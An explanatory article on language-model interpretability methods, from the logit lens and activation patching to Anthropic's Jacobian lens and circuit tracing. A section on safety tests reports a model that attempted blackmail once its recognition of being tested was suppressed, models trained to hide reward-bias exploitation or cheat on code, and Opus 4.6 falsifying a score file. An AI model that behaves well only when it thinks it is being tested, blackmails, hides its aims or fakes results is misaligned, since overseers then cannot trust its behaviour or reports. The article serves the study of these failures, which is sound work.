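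The researchers also ran interventions, using *activation patching*, the technique of copying an activation from one run into another. They paired a clean prompt, such as "The number of a's in apple is", with a corrupted one in which the word was "ada". They measured the model's preference for the clean prompt's answer as

Δ = logit of the correct count − average logit of the other two

and then copied one activation at a time from the clean run into the corrupted run. The score for each activation is

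restoration = (Δ patched − Δ corrupted) / (Δ clean − Δ corrupted)

If Δ is 2 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run, a patch that raises the corrupted run's Δ to 0.5 restores half the difference and scores 50 percent. A patch that lowers it to −1.3 scores −10 percent, which suggests that the component works against the correct answer.

No single attention head carried the letter count to the end of the prompt. Heads in many layers had small positive effects, mostly below 5 percent. One head in Qwen2.5-3B consistently scored between −10 and −15 percent, which Datta and colleagues take as support for suppression in the last layer. But they identify it as head 4 of layer 32, and Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers, so it can't be part of the last-layer attention block whose effect they measured with the lens.

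The patching experiments also used different prompts from the lens analysis. They included only pairs in which Δ was positive for the clean prompt, meaning the model already gave the correct count a higher logit than the average of the other two. This excludes the cases in which the model most strongly favoured a wrong count. A more direct test, which Datta and colleagues don't report, would be to switch off the late blocks when the model is about to give a wrong count and see whether it gives the correct one instead. Their results are good evidence that the models have much more information about spelling than their answers reflect, but the claim that particular late blocks suppress it is still a hypothesis.

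### Is there a layer where the model decides?

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) argue in *The Hard Decision Layer* that models settle on answers to multiple-choice questions abruptly, at a depth that is nearly fixed for each model. They tested four assistant models on 100 questions from each of four datasets, with four options per question and no written reasoning. At every layer, they used the logit lens to rank the tokens A, B, C and D.

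For each question, they took the option that the model eventually chose and recorded its rank at each layer. If r_ℓ is the average of these ranks at layer ℓ, the *hard decision layer* is the one with the largest improvement:

decision layer = the ℓ for which r_(ℓ−1) − r_ℓ is largest

These results are for CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge. Chance would give an average rank of 2.5, and an average rank of 1 means the eventual choice is already first on every question.

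| Model | Decision layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Final accuracy | Change in average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 25 of 36 | 26% | 87% | 86% | 2.42 to 1.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 | 24% | 63% | 80% | 2.54 to 1.52 |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 32 of 40 | 30% | 56% | 72% | 2.45 to 1.73 |
| Mistral 7B | 20 of 32 | 45% | 68% | 76% | 1.97 to 1.36 |

The decision layer was the same on all four datasets for Qwen and Mistral. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, it moved from layer 18 to 23 for Llama and from 32 to 33 for Granite. In further tests with Qwen and Llama, offering three or five options didn't change the decision layer. Additional training didn't change it either, except that Llama's layer on SuperGPQA returned to 18.

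The definition would find a decision layer in any model, because even a gradual curve has a steepest point, so the size of the jump matters more than its existence. Qwen's jump is large, with the eventual answer going from near-chance to first place on almost every question in a single layer. The other three models still change many of their answers after the decision layer. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest that developers could remove the layers after the decision layer, which make up 44 percent of Llama's layers, and keep competitive accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, however, Llama's accuracy at the decision layer is still 17 points below its final level.

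The jump could also mark the point where an answer becomes readable through W_U. A model might have selected an option by its content several layers earlier and converted it into the letter "C" at layer 25. The logit lens wouldn't distinguish this from selecting the option at layer 25, especially since Belrose and colleagues found that the lens can miss information in early layers that a trained correction reveals.

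The results for different labels fit this alternative. With options labelled A to D, Qwen's accuracy on QASC, a set of science questions, rose from 31 to 70 percent at the decision layer and reached 72 percent by the final layer. When the researchers labelled the same options i to iv, accuracy rose from 27 to 57 percent at the decision layer and reached 77 percent by the final layer. The later layers therefore added 20 points with Roman numerals, compared with 2 with letters. On mathematics problems with free-text answers, Qwen's top token also tended to stabilize around layer 25, but less clearly.

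Evidence from Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal indicates that in these models, the letter of the eventual answer usually becomes readable within a small range of layers, and almost all at once in Qwen3 4B. Because they altered no activations, their results don't establish when the choice is made. They could test this by copying an activation from a question whose answer is C into one whose answer is A, at different depths, and seeing from which layer onwards the output changes to C.

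### Mistaking readouts for thoughts

Each layer passes the whole residual stream to the next, not a single word, and the table shows only which tokens scored highest when the lens was applied to that stream. The change from "London" to "Rome" in the invented Colosseum table therefore doesn't show that the model considered London and then corrected itself. "London" might appear because the stream represents a European city in general, or because its coordinates at that layer don't quite match those of the last layer.

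In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) describe a workshop where 13 philosophy graduate students tried the logit lens on their own prompts. One student wanted to know whether gender stereotypes appear in middle layers and entered "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several layers ranked "steward" highly before the model output "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student doubted that the result supported firm conclusions about the model's general behaviour, and it does not establish that the model thought of a stereotype and then rejected it. A first step towards firmer conclusions would be to try many similar prompts.

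Even a token that shows up reliably may play no part in the answer. The lens can also miss information that the model uses, as nostalgebraist found with a text that used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word reached the top of the ranking only in the very last layers. Earlier layers must have carried some information about it in a form that the lens didn't show as a prediction.

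Activation patching can test whether the model uses an activation. Lincroft and colleagues give Llama 3.1 70B the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and apply the lens to the activation at "Tower" after layer 20. "France" ranks first and "Paris" third, although the next word in the prompt is "is", so the readout reflects associations with the tower more than a guess at the next token. They then run the model on "The Colosseum is in the city of" and, at the same layer, replace the activation at "um", the last piece of "Colosseum", with the one from "Tower". The model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome".

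The activation therefore contains enough information to change the answer in this pair of prompts. But the patch replaces all 8,192 numbers at that position, and the readable tokens reflect only some of the information in them. To show that the part the lens decodes as "Paris" is responsible, a researcher would have to change only that part.

Patches in late layers are even less specific. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compares activations for words with two meanings, such as "bear" in "The grizzly bear caught salmon" and "She couldn't bear the weight of her grief". In three models, the activations for the two meanings differed most in the middle layers and became more alike towards the end, while the predictions grew further apart. Late activations still determined the output when the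 researchers swapped them between sentences. At the last layer this is almost guaranteed, because the program computes a position's logits from that activation alone.

### A lens for non-experts

The students in the workshop had to run Python code and interpret heatmaps, which most of them had rarely used. Lincroft and colleagues therefore built PatchLens, a website where users can apply the logit lens and activation patching without programming. The models run on NDIF, the research service at Northeastern University, and range from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 405B.

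PatchLens displays a grid with one row for each token of the prompt and one column for each layer. Each cell contains the top predicted token for that position and layer, with darker shading for a higher probability. Clicking a cell opens a longer ranked list. The user patches an activation by dragging a cell from one prompt's grid to the same layer of another's, and a third grid shows the result. Guided exercises use prompts known to give clear results.

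The website uses the logit lens because the alternatives need training for every model. The logit lens makes it easy to add models, but its readouts from early layers can be misleading. Lincroft and colleagues explain these limits next to the readouts.

Sixty-one people with no formal background in AI took part in a study of PatchLens. Thirty-two used it, and 29 used Transformer Explainer, an interactive website about the parts of a transformer. All of them then took a 13-question test on how language models produce text. The PatchLens group averaged 7.44 correct answers and the other group 8.66. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 points worse to 0.34 points better for PatchLens. The comparison is therefore inconclusive, but a large advantage for PatchLens is unlikely. Nobody was tested beforehand, so the scores don't measure how much anyone learned.

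The groups differed more clearly in what they did. Twenty-one of the 32 PatchLens users wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. PatchLens users also reported slightly less mental effort, with a median of 7 out of 10 instead of 8. More PatchLens users had trouble with the controls, while more Transformer Explainer users struggled with technical terms. PatchLens scored 59.1 on a standard usability scale, below the benchmark of 68 for acceptable usability.

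None of the test questions required participants to interpret a lens readout or to distinguish information that is present from information the model uses. Some comments suggest that participants still find these tasks difficult. One PatchLens user liked seeing "all of the possibilities the AI ran through", as if the tokens in the grid were options the model considered one after another.

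## Reading intermediate steps that the model does not write

The patch that turned "Rome" into "Paris" replaced every number in an activation, so researchers couldn't tell whether the readable part caused the change. Anthropic has since developed the *Jacobian lens*, which lets researchers swap one readable concept for another and leave the rest of the activation unchanged (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026). They used it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, to look for concepts that the model computes on the way to an answer but never writes.

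### How the lens labels an activation

If one number in a middle layer changed slightly, the change would pass through the remaining layers and alter the final residual stream, both at the same position and, through attention, at later ones. The *Jacobian* records these effects in a matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the change in the i-th number of the final stream per unit of change in the j-th number of the middle-layer activation. Multiplying the matrix by a small change in the activation gives the approximate change in the final stream.

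Gurnee and colleagues calculated Jacobians for 1,000 excerpts from text like that used in training, each 128 tokens long, and averaged them:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all prompts and all positions t and t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream after layer ℓ at position t, and t′ is the same position or a later one. The lens then uses J_ℓ in place of all the remaining layers:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

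(For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers stopped one layer short of the end, because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readouts.)

In the earlier soup example, one layer stored (3, 1) as (−1, 3) and a later layer turned it back. The Jacobian of that turn has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Multiplying this Jacobian by (−1, 3) gives 0 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 3 and (−1) × (−1) + 0 × 3 = 1, so the lens recovers (3, 1) and ranks "hot" first. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Few layers remain near the end of the network, so the identity is a good approximation there and the two lenses give almost the same readouts.

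Averaging separates a pattern's general effect on the model's output from its effect in one particular prompt. Suppose strengthening a pattern raises the logit of "spider" by 0.1 in each of 1,000 prompts. In only one of them, a question about how many legs a spider has, it also raises the logit of "8" by 2. With the Jacobian from that prompt alone, the lens would label the pattern "8". In the average, the effect on "8" shrinks to 0.002 while the effect on "spider" is still 0.1, so the lens labels the pattern "spider".

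As expected, the tuned lens tends to skip such intermediate steps. On a question with the intermediate step "Mars" and the answer "red", it ranked "red" first from 38 percent of the way through the network onward. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". In six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the Jacobian lens found those steps more reliably than either older lens, though its lead over the logit lens was small in two of the sets. It beat both even with an average over only ten prompts.

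### Swapping a spider for an ant

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider and then retrieve the number of legs spiders have. In Sonnet 4.5, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

To test whether the model used this concept, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged it for another. At each layer, every token in the vocabulary has a *lens vector*, its row in the matrix W_U J_ℓ. Apart from the effect of normalization, a token's score in the lens is the dot product of its lens vector with the activation. A swap measures how much of two lens vectors the activation contains and exchanges the two amounts:

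h̃ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where V holds the two vectors, c the two amounts, and σ reverses their order. Suppose the vectors for "spider" and "ant" are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the activation is (5, 1, 7). The amounts are 5 and 1, so the swap produces (1, 5, 7). The third number, which belongs to neither concept, stays the same. Real lens vectors are rarely at right angles, so the program finds the amounts by a least-squares fit.

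After this swap at every token position, the model's most likely answer changed from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant.

Across the successful trials, swaps of the intermediate concept (such as "spider" for "ant") took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swaps of the answer (such as "8" for "6"). This suggests that the model uses the animal before it has computed the number. If swapping the animals had changed the answer only because the vector for "spider" contained some of the vector for "8", both kinds of swap should have taken effect at the same depth.

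In 50 two-step questions, swapping in a random replacement from the same category produced the matching new answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Swaps can also change words the model plans to write later. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" at the start of the next line, and the model ended that line with "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended with "morning light", so the planned rhyme had influenced the word before it.

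The same swap can affect several kinds of question. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that when the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, the model answered "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan". Swaps worked best for countries, producing the expected answer in 42 of 48 trials, and never worked for number words. Across all four categories, which also included months and animals, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, rising to 101 when the researchers doubled the strength.

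Most failures involved concepts that appeared only weakly in the lens before the swap. The model may handle small numbers in a way the lens doesn't detect, or represent them with patterns that don't match the lens vectors of the number tokens.

### Arithmetic during a copying task

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while evaluating 3² − 2. They applied the lens at "ook", a token in the middle of "crookedly". Early readouts included "arithmetic" and "math", later ones showed "nine", and still later ones "seven". The last few layers predicted "edly", the rest of the word. The model wrote no numbers in its output. When they told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits instead, "orange" ranked first at the same token over a range of layers.

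The target almost never reached the top of the readout when the prompt didn't mention it. Simply mentioning it had nearly the same effect as telling the model to concentrate on it. Telling the model not to think about the target made little difference, but describing it as irrelevant to the task made it appear much less often. The readouts therefore depend somewhat on the instructions, but seeing "orange" in a readout is weak evidence that the model deliberately held a fruit in mind.

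The copying experiment showed that "nine" was readable, but because it included no swap, it didn't show whether the model used "nine" to reach "seven". A test with a different calculation did include a swap. It used the prompt "(4+17)*2+7=", for which the correct steps are 21, 42 and 49. In Opus 4.5, 21 reached the top of the readout at about 71 percent of the depth, followed by 42 about eight percentage points later, and then 49.

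The researchers then put the same wrong number, 63, into Sonnet 4.5 in place of different steps. If the model carries on calculating from the swapped number, the answers should be

63 + 7 = 70, when 63 replaces 42

63 × 2 + 7 = 133, when 63 replaces 21

In each case, the predicted answer became the model's first choice. This is stronger evidence than a changed answer alone, because the same number led to two different results, each matching the remaining steps. Replacing "doubled", another word in the readout, with "tripled" also gave the expected answer, 70 (21 × 3 + 7).

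### A small part of the activation

The swaps show that lens vectors can change an answer, but other directions in the activation might work just as well. To compare them, Gurnee and colleagues built a representation of each concept without using the lens. They gave the model prompts such as "Tell me about soccer", saved the activation just before its response, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts.

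They then split the result into two parts. The first was the best approximation they could build by adding positive multiples of 16 lens vectors, and the second was the remainder. They limited the number of vectors because the vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so with enough lens vectors they could have reproduced almost any activation. *J-space* is their name for the set of activations that can be built from a few lens vectors.

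The lens part accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the concept's variance, which is roughly the squared length of the concept vector. If the concept vector had length 10, the lens part would have length about 2.5.

In one test, the researchers told the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They swapped the chosen item for another and checked whether the replacement reached the model's five most likely outputs. In a second test, they used two-step questions like the one about the spider and checked whether the answer changed to match the replacement. For that test, they represented each concept by averaging activations from different prompts that implied it, and built the lens part from 25 vectors.

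| | Naming an item: replacement in top five | Two-step question: answer changes to match |
|---|---|---|
| Swap of the lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| Swap of the lens part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Swap of the remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Swap of the remainder, lens part held at its original value | 0% | 6% |
| Share of variance in the lens part | 6–7% | 10–15% |

The naming test favours the lens, because the researchers built the lens to find patterns that affect what the model says. They also scaled both parts to the same size before swapping them, which made the lens part much larger than it normally is. The result therefore shows that the lens directions are unusually effective for their size. The two-step test is more informative because the intermediate concept never appears in the text.

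The remainder still changed 28 percent of the two-step answers. This fell to 6 percent when the researchers stopped later layers from updating the lens part, so most of the effect seems to have passed through it. But holding the lens part fixed also kept the original concept in place. The test therefore shows that the lens part usually determines the answer when the two parts represent different concepts, but not that the model can't use the remainder.

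Lens vectors can also determine what a model reports about its own activations. In one experiment, the prompt said that someone might have planted a thought in the model, and the researchers began the model's answer with a claim that it had detected one. With nothing planted, the model's most likely answer was "elephant". When the researchers added the lens vector for "lightning" to the prompt's activations, the model named lightning instead. Across 100 concepts, it named the planted one in most trials.

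A small group of attention heads apparently carries this information from the prompt to the answer. The rate of correct reports fell from 54 to 9 percent when the 1 percent of heads that copied lens vectors most strongly and faithfully were switched off. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads didn't lower the rate.

Research from March 2026 found that a model can detect that a thought was planted without being able to identify the thought. The lightning experiment doesn't test detection, because the answer already claimed that a planted thought had been detected. The reply "elephant" also shows that a model can name a specific thought as planted when none was.

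### Tasks that don't depend on the readout

Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, then swapped the name of the language in the lens for another, such as French. When asked which language a Spanish passage was in, the model answered "French". When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It also still detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish.

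The name of the language appeared in the readouts about equally often in all these tasks, so no one could have told from the readouts alone when the name mattered. To continue the passage, the model must have used information about the language in some other form.

Information can also influence the output without appearing in the lens. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed length, it broke the lines at about the right place, although the readouts contained no numbers. When asked how many characters a line had, the model answered 46, and numbers did appear in the readouts. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65. When asked only for the first letter of the count, the model answered "F" before the swap and "S" after it. The same swap did not change where the model broke the lines.

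For a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest lens vectors at every position across a range of layers. They kept the vectors for tokens the model was already likely to write next, to avoid blocking the answer itself. The strongest version reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero. Scores on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a text hardly changed. Translations, summaries and sonnets became worse than those of an unaltered Haiku 4.5.

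Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working than when it had to answer immediately. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that written steps can replace some of the steps the model would otherwise hold in its activations.

The researchers call the tasks that still work without the J-space automatic and those that fail flexible, and suggest that "automatic" could be defined for language models as not depending on the J-space. Under that definition, the claim that automatic tasks don't need the J-space is true by construction. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot predict which group a new task will fall into.

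### Unwritten assessments in safety tests

Reading a model's intermediate steps might reveal that it suspects a test or is considering something harmful. Gurnee and colleagues examined a well-known scenario in which Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. The lens showed "leverage" at the emails about the affair, "threat" and "survival" at the shutdown notice, and "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt.

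These words could simply describe the story, which almost any reader would recognise as an opportunity for blackmail. The unaltered model didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs.

The researchers then removed the lens vectors of 28 tokens related to tests and fiction, such as "fake", "scenario" and "benchmark". The share of runs in which the model wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71 to 3 percent, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. In most of the others it still refused because blackmail is wrong. The experiment suggests that some of the model's good behaviour depended on recognising a test. But the researchers compared the altered model only with the unaltered one. Removing 28 unrelated vectors would have shown how much of the change came simply from damaging the model.

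Readouts may be more useful when a model behaves normally but has a hidden aim. In earlier research, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this from users. Even when the model was asked "What is 17 times 23?", the Jacobian lens showed "reward" and "bias" at the start of the response. It showed neither word in a comparison model without this training, and the logit lens showed neither in the trained model.

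A second model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Its readouts included "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" when it was given an ordinary request for code to check credit card numbers. Similar words had appeared before the model had any reinforcement learning, when it had only learned from documents describing such cheating, so they may reflect familiarity with the subject as well as an intention to deceive. The researchers also knew what they had trained into these models, which helped them choose the words to count. An auditor looking for an unknown aim would have to recognise the relevant words among thousands of readouts.

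Anthropic also used the lens before releasing Opus 4.6. In one test, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the file containing the score instead. "Manipulation" appeared in the lens readout as the model typed the false values. An auditor could already see the edit in the record of the model's actions, so here the readout adds a possible interpretation of it.

Gurnee and colleagues consider the lens useful for choosing which transcripts to examine more closely. They don't claim that a clean readout rules out harmful plans, since a well-practised behaviour might not pass through the J-space.

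### Replications and objections

Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude, but Anthropic released code for the lens, and the website Neuronpedia has a demonstration with open models. Anthropic also invited outside experts to respond to the research and published their replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One of the experts was Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He reproduced some of the findings on an open model.

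A hobbyist who tried the Jacobian lens on two small GPT-2 models had less success. It ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in one model and at 22 of 23 in the other. This ranking is weak evidence about intermediate steps, and the Jacobian lens was also the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token in Sonnet 4.5. In GPT-2 it also did worse on the following five tokens. That result is harder to dismiss because the lens's averaging includes effects on later tokens. The hobbyist didn't test for intermediate steps, so the results don't contradict those from Claude, but they do raise doubts about whether the method works on very small models. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how the J-space depends on a model's size.

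The paper's title refers to *global workspace theory*, which holds that many processes in the brain share a small amount of information through a common channel. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop a version of this theory, pointed out gaps in an early draft. In their version, information enters the workspace abruptly, either fully or not at all, and the draft hadn't shown that this happens in language models.

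To test the idea in the published version, the researchers fed the model blends of two country names, made by mixing their embeddings in different proportions. In the early layers, the activation changed gradually with the proportions. From about 38 percent of the way through the layers, it was usually close to the activation for one country or the other, with a sharp switch between them. This test didn't use the lens, so it is independent evidence that something changes at the depth where the lens's readouts start to make sense.

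Dehaene and Naccache also thought the workspace looked too large. About 25 lens vectors are active at once, whereas human working memory typically holds three or four items. But several vectors often represent one idea. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, the readouts at any point contained only about six of them across all layers, and one or two in a single layer. When the list came from a single category, such as animals, the readouts also included many animals that the model hadn't reached yet, so a word in the lens doesn't necessarily stand for a separate item.

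Dehaene and Naccache think the J-space is close to what their theory calls conscious access, but they urge caution in comparing Claude with a human mind. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience.

### What the lens misses

The lens has one vector for each token, so it has no single vector for a concept that takes several tokens. "Blackmail" appears only as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". A reader may guess the full word, but swapping one concept for another requires a vector for each whole concept. Gurnee and colleagues therefore tried a different method for about 12,700 common words. Claude wrote short passages that led up to each word without including it, and the researchers derived a vector from the model's average activation just before the word would have appeared. With these vectors, replacing Tchaikovsky with Beethoven changed the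 model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. The method has some of the tuned lens's faults, including a tendency to show the answer too early, and someone must choose the words in advance.

A list of tokens also leaves out how concepts relate to one another. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to a statement, a question or a mistaken guess that the model later corrects. At some positions, the highest-ranked tokens make no sense to the researchers, who can't tell whether they are noise or represent concepts the researchers don't recognise.

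In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise. The model may not yet have formed concepts that it could put into words, or it may store them in a form that the average Jacobian doesn't capture. The experiment with blended country names shows a real change at the end of these layers but doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

Even in the layers where the lens works best, the J-space accounts for at most 10 percent of the variance in the activations. Much of the rest seems to concern grammar and bookkeeping, such as whether a token is the first digit of a page range. But the rest also includes some of the calculation in "(4+17)*2+7=". The lens showed 21 as a finished result, and swapping the 4 or the 17 for another number in the J-space had almost no effect on the answer. The model apparently adds the first two numbers in a part of the activation that the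 lens doesn't show.

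## Tracing how a model adds two numbers

The Jacobian lens showed 21 as the sum of 4 and 17, but not how Claude had added them. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, March 2025) had traced a similar sum in more detail in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's lightweight model at the time. The model correctly completed the prompt "calc: 36+59=" with 95, and the researchers looked for the *features* that led to this answer. A feature is a direction in activation space that researchers take to stand for one concept, such as "the sum ends in 5".

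### Two paths to 95

Children usually learn to add 36 and 59 from the right. They add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model instead uses two sets of features in parallel, one for the approximate size of the sum and the other for its last digit.

| Stage | Approximate size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Add something near 57 | Add something ending in 9 |
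| Lookup | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
| Result | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

The features in the middle row are called *lookup-table* features. The model appears to have memorized the addition table for single digits, as many people do.

Both paths then contribute to the logits of the possible answers. Suppose the size path adds 3 to the logit of 92, 2 to that of 95 and nothing to that of 85, while the last-digit path adds 3 to the logit of every number ending in 5. The totals are 3 for 92, 5 for 95 and 3 for 85. If these were the only candidates, 95 would have a probability of 79 percent, although neither path alone singles it out.

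The estimate of the sum can be rough because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart. Any estimate between 90 and 100 is closer to 95 than to 85 or 105. The model can also add without carrying, because an estimate of the whole sum already includes the ten that a child would carry.

To work out what each feature responds to, the researchers recorded its activity at the equals sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted it on a square grid. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, in either order, appears as 200 evenly spaced points.

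That lookup feature was also active in texts without a written sum. One was a table of astronomical measurements, each lasting 38 or 39 minutes. When a measurement began at minute 6 of the hour, the feature became active just before the model predicted the end time, minute 45. The model can also use the result of a lookup as an intermediate step. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards writing "9". Other features, which respond to the type of expression, help the model multiply the 9 by 3 instead, and it answers 27.

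### How the model explained its answer

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model in a chat what 36 + 59 is, and then how it got the result. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. When they traced the sum in this longer conversation, they found the same features and the same two paths as before.

The model described the school method, which does give 95, but the trace shows that it used a different one. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning to explain addition separately from learning to do it. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and it learned to add as training adjusted its weights until its sums came out right. Learning by imitation doesn't require the explanation to match the computation. The reply isn't evidence that the model lied, because the experiment gives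 no sign that it could have reported its real method and chose to hide it.

The model wrote this explanation after its answer, so the explanation can't have helped produce the answer. Reasoning that a model writes before answering can influence the answer, although it too may misdescribe the computation.

The comparison depends on the trace being correct. The trace comes from a simplified substitute for the model, which the researchers built because the model's own neurons seemed too hard to interpret.

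### Why one neuron seemed to have several meanings

In one small language model, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*, and the usual explanation for them is *superposition*. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives the basic argument. A network with 1,000 neurons could represent only 1,000 concepts if it reserved one neuron for each, but it can represent many more if each concept has its own pattern across several neurons.

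Suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts, with these patterns:

dog = (1, 0)

apple = (−0.5, 0.87)

heart = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later step measures how strongly each concept is present by taking the dot product of the concept's pattern with the activation and setting negative results to zero. For a text about a dog, the activation is (1, 0) and the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so only "dog" remains. If a dog and an apple appear together, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and both concepts score only 0.5. The arrangement works well as long as the concepts rarely occur together. But someone who looked only at the first neuron would see it respond to dogs, apples and hearts.

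### Learning the features

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to separate these overlapping patterns. Researchers train it on activations saved from the model. It turns each activation x into a long list of feature strengths a, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the list:

a = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

x̂ = W_dec a

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training adjusts both matrices and b to minimize

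‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ aᵢ

The first term measures how badly the rebuilt activation matches the original. The second penalizes active features, and λ sets the size of the penalty. (Developers also limit the length of each feature's output vector, since the network could otherwise avoid the penalty with tiny strengths and huge vectors.)

The penalty can also distort the result. In the example above, the autoencoder can rebuild (0.5, 0.87) from "dog" and "apple", each at strength 1, with a penalty of 2λ. A spare feature pointing along (0.5, 0.87) would let it rebuild the same activation with a penalty of only λ. When dogs and apples often appear together in the training text, the autoencoder may learn a "dog with apple" feature that the model itself doesn't use. Barez and colleagues list further problems, including duplicate features and features that change when training starts from different random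 numbers.

An autoencoder describes an activation but not what the model does with it. For that, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on method, used a *transcoder*. It takes the input of a feed-forward block and learns to predict the block's output, so it can stand in for the block. In their *cross-layer* version, a feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's block and of every later one:

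ŷ_ℓ = Σ over ℓ′ ≤ ℓ of W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) a_ℓ′

Here ŷ_ℓ is the predicted output of the block in layer ℓ, and a_ℓ′ contains the strengths of the features in layer ℓ′. One feature can then replace what might otherwise be a chain of similar features in successive layers, which makes the circuits much simpler. As with the autoencoder, training balances accuracy against the number of active features.

The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, but typically only about a hundred were active at any one token, few enough to list.

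### A substitute for the model

Researchers build a *replacement model* by replacing all the feed-forward blocks with the transcoder and leaving attention unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on a small 18-layer test model, not on Claude. With their largest transcoder, the replacement model's top prediction for the next token matched the original's in 50 percent of cases. This figure leaves out the easiest predictions, because they used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence.

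Because the substitute disagrees with the original model half the time, it is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. The researchers therefore build a *local replacement model* for each prompt. They add back the difference between each block's real output and the transcoder's prediction as an error term. They also fix the attention weights and the scaling factors of layer normalization at the values the original model computed for that prompt.

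The local version gives the same output as the original on that prompt, but only because the researchers corrected each difference with a fixed error term. If a block outputs 10 and the transcoder predicts 8, the error term is 2. If the input then changes, the block might output 5 and the transcoder might predict 4. The error term is still 2, so the substitute gives 6 instead of 5. Matching outputs on the original prompt therefore don't show that the substitute and the model compute the answer in the same way.

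### From a million connections to a diagram

An *attribution graph* shows how the parts of the local replacement model influence one another on one prompt. Its nodes are the tokens' embeddings, the active features, the error terms and the logits of likely outputs. With attention and normalization fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

effect of s on t = a_s · w(s→t)

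where a_s is the strength of feature s and w(s→t) is the combined weight of all direct routes from s to t. The total input to a feature is the sum of the effects on it.

Suppose the feature for "the sum ends in 5" receives input from a lookup feature with strength 4 and weight 0.7, which contributes 2.8. Another feature contributes 0.2 and an error term contributes 0.5, so the lookup feature accounts for 80 percent of the total of 3.5. The analyst can then break down the lookup feature's input in the same way and work back towards the prompt.

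Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. A pruning program estimates how much each node influences the output, both directly and through other nodes, and removes the least important ones. With the usual settings, this cuts the number of nodes about tenfold, and the graph accounts for about 20 percent less of the model's behaviour. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Researchers then label each feature based on the texts that activate it, and group features that seem to play the same role. The table of the two paths summarizes such groups.

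### Testing the diagram on the real model

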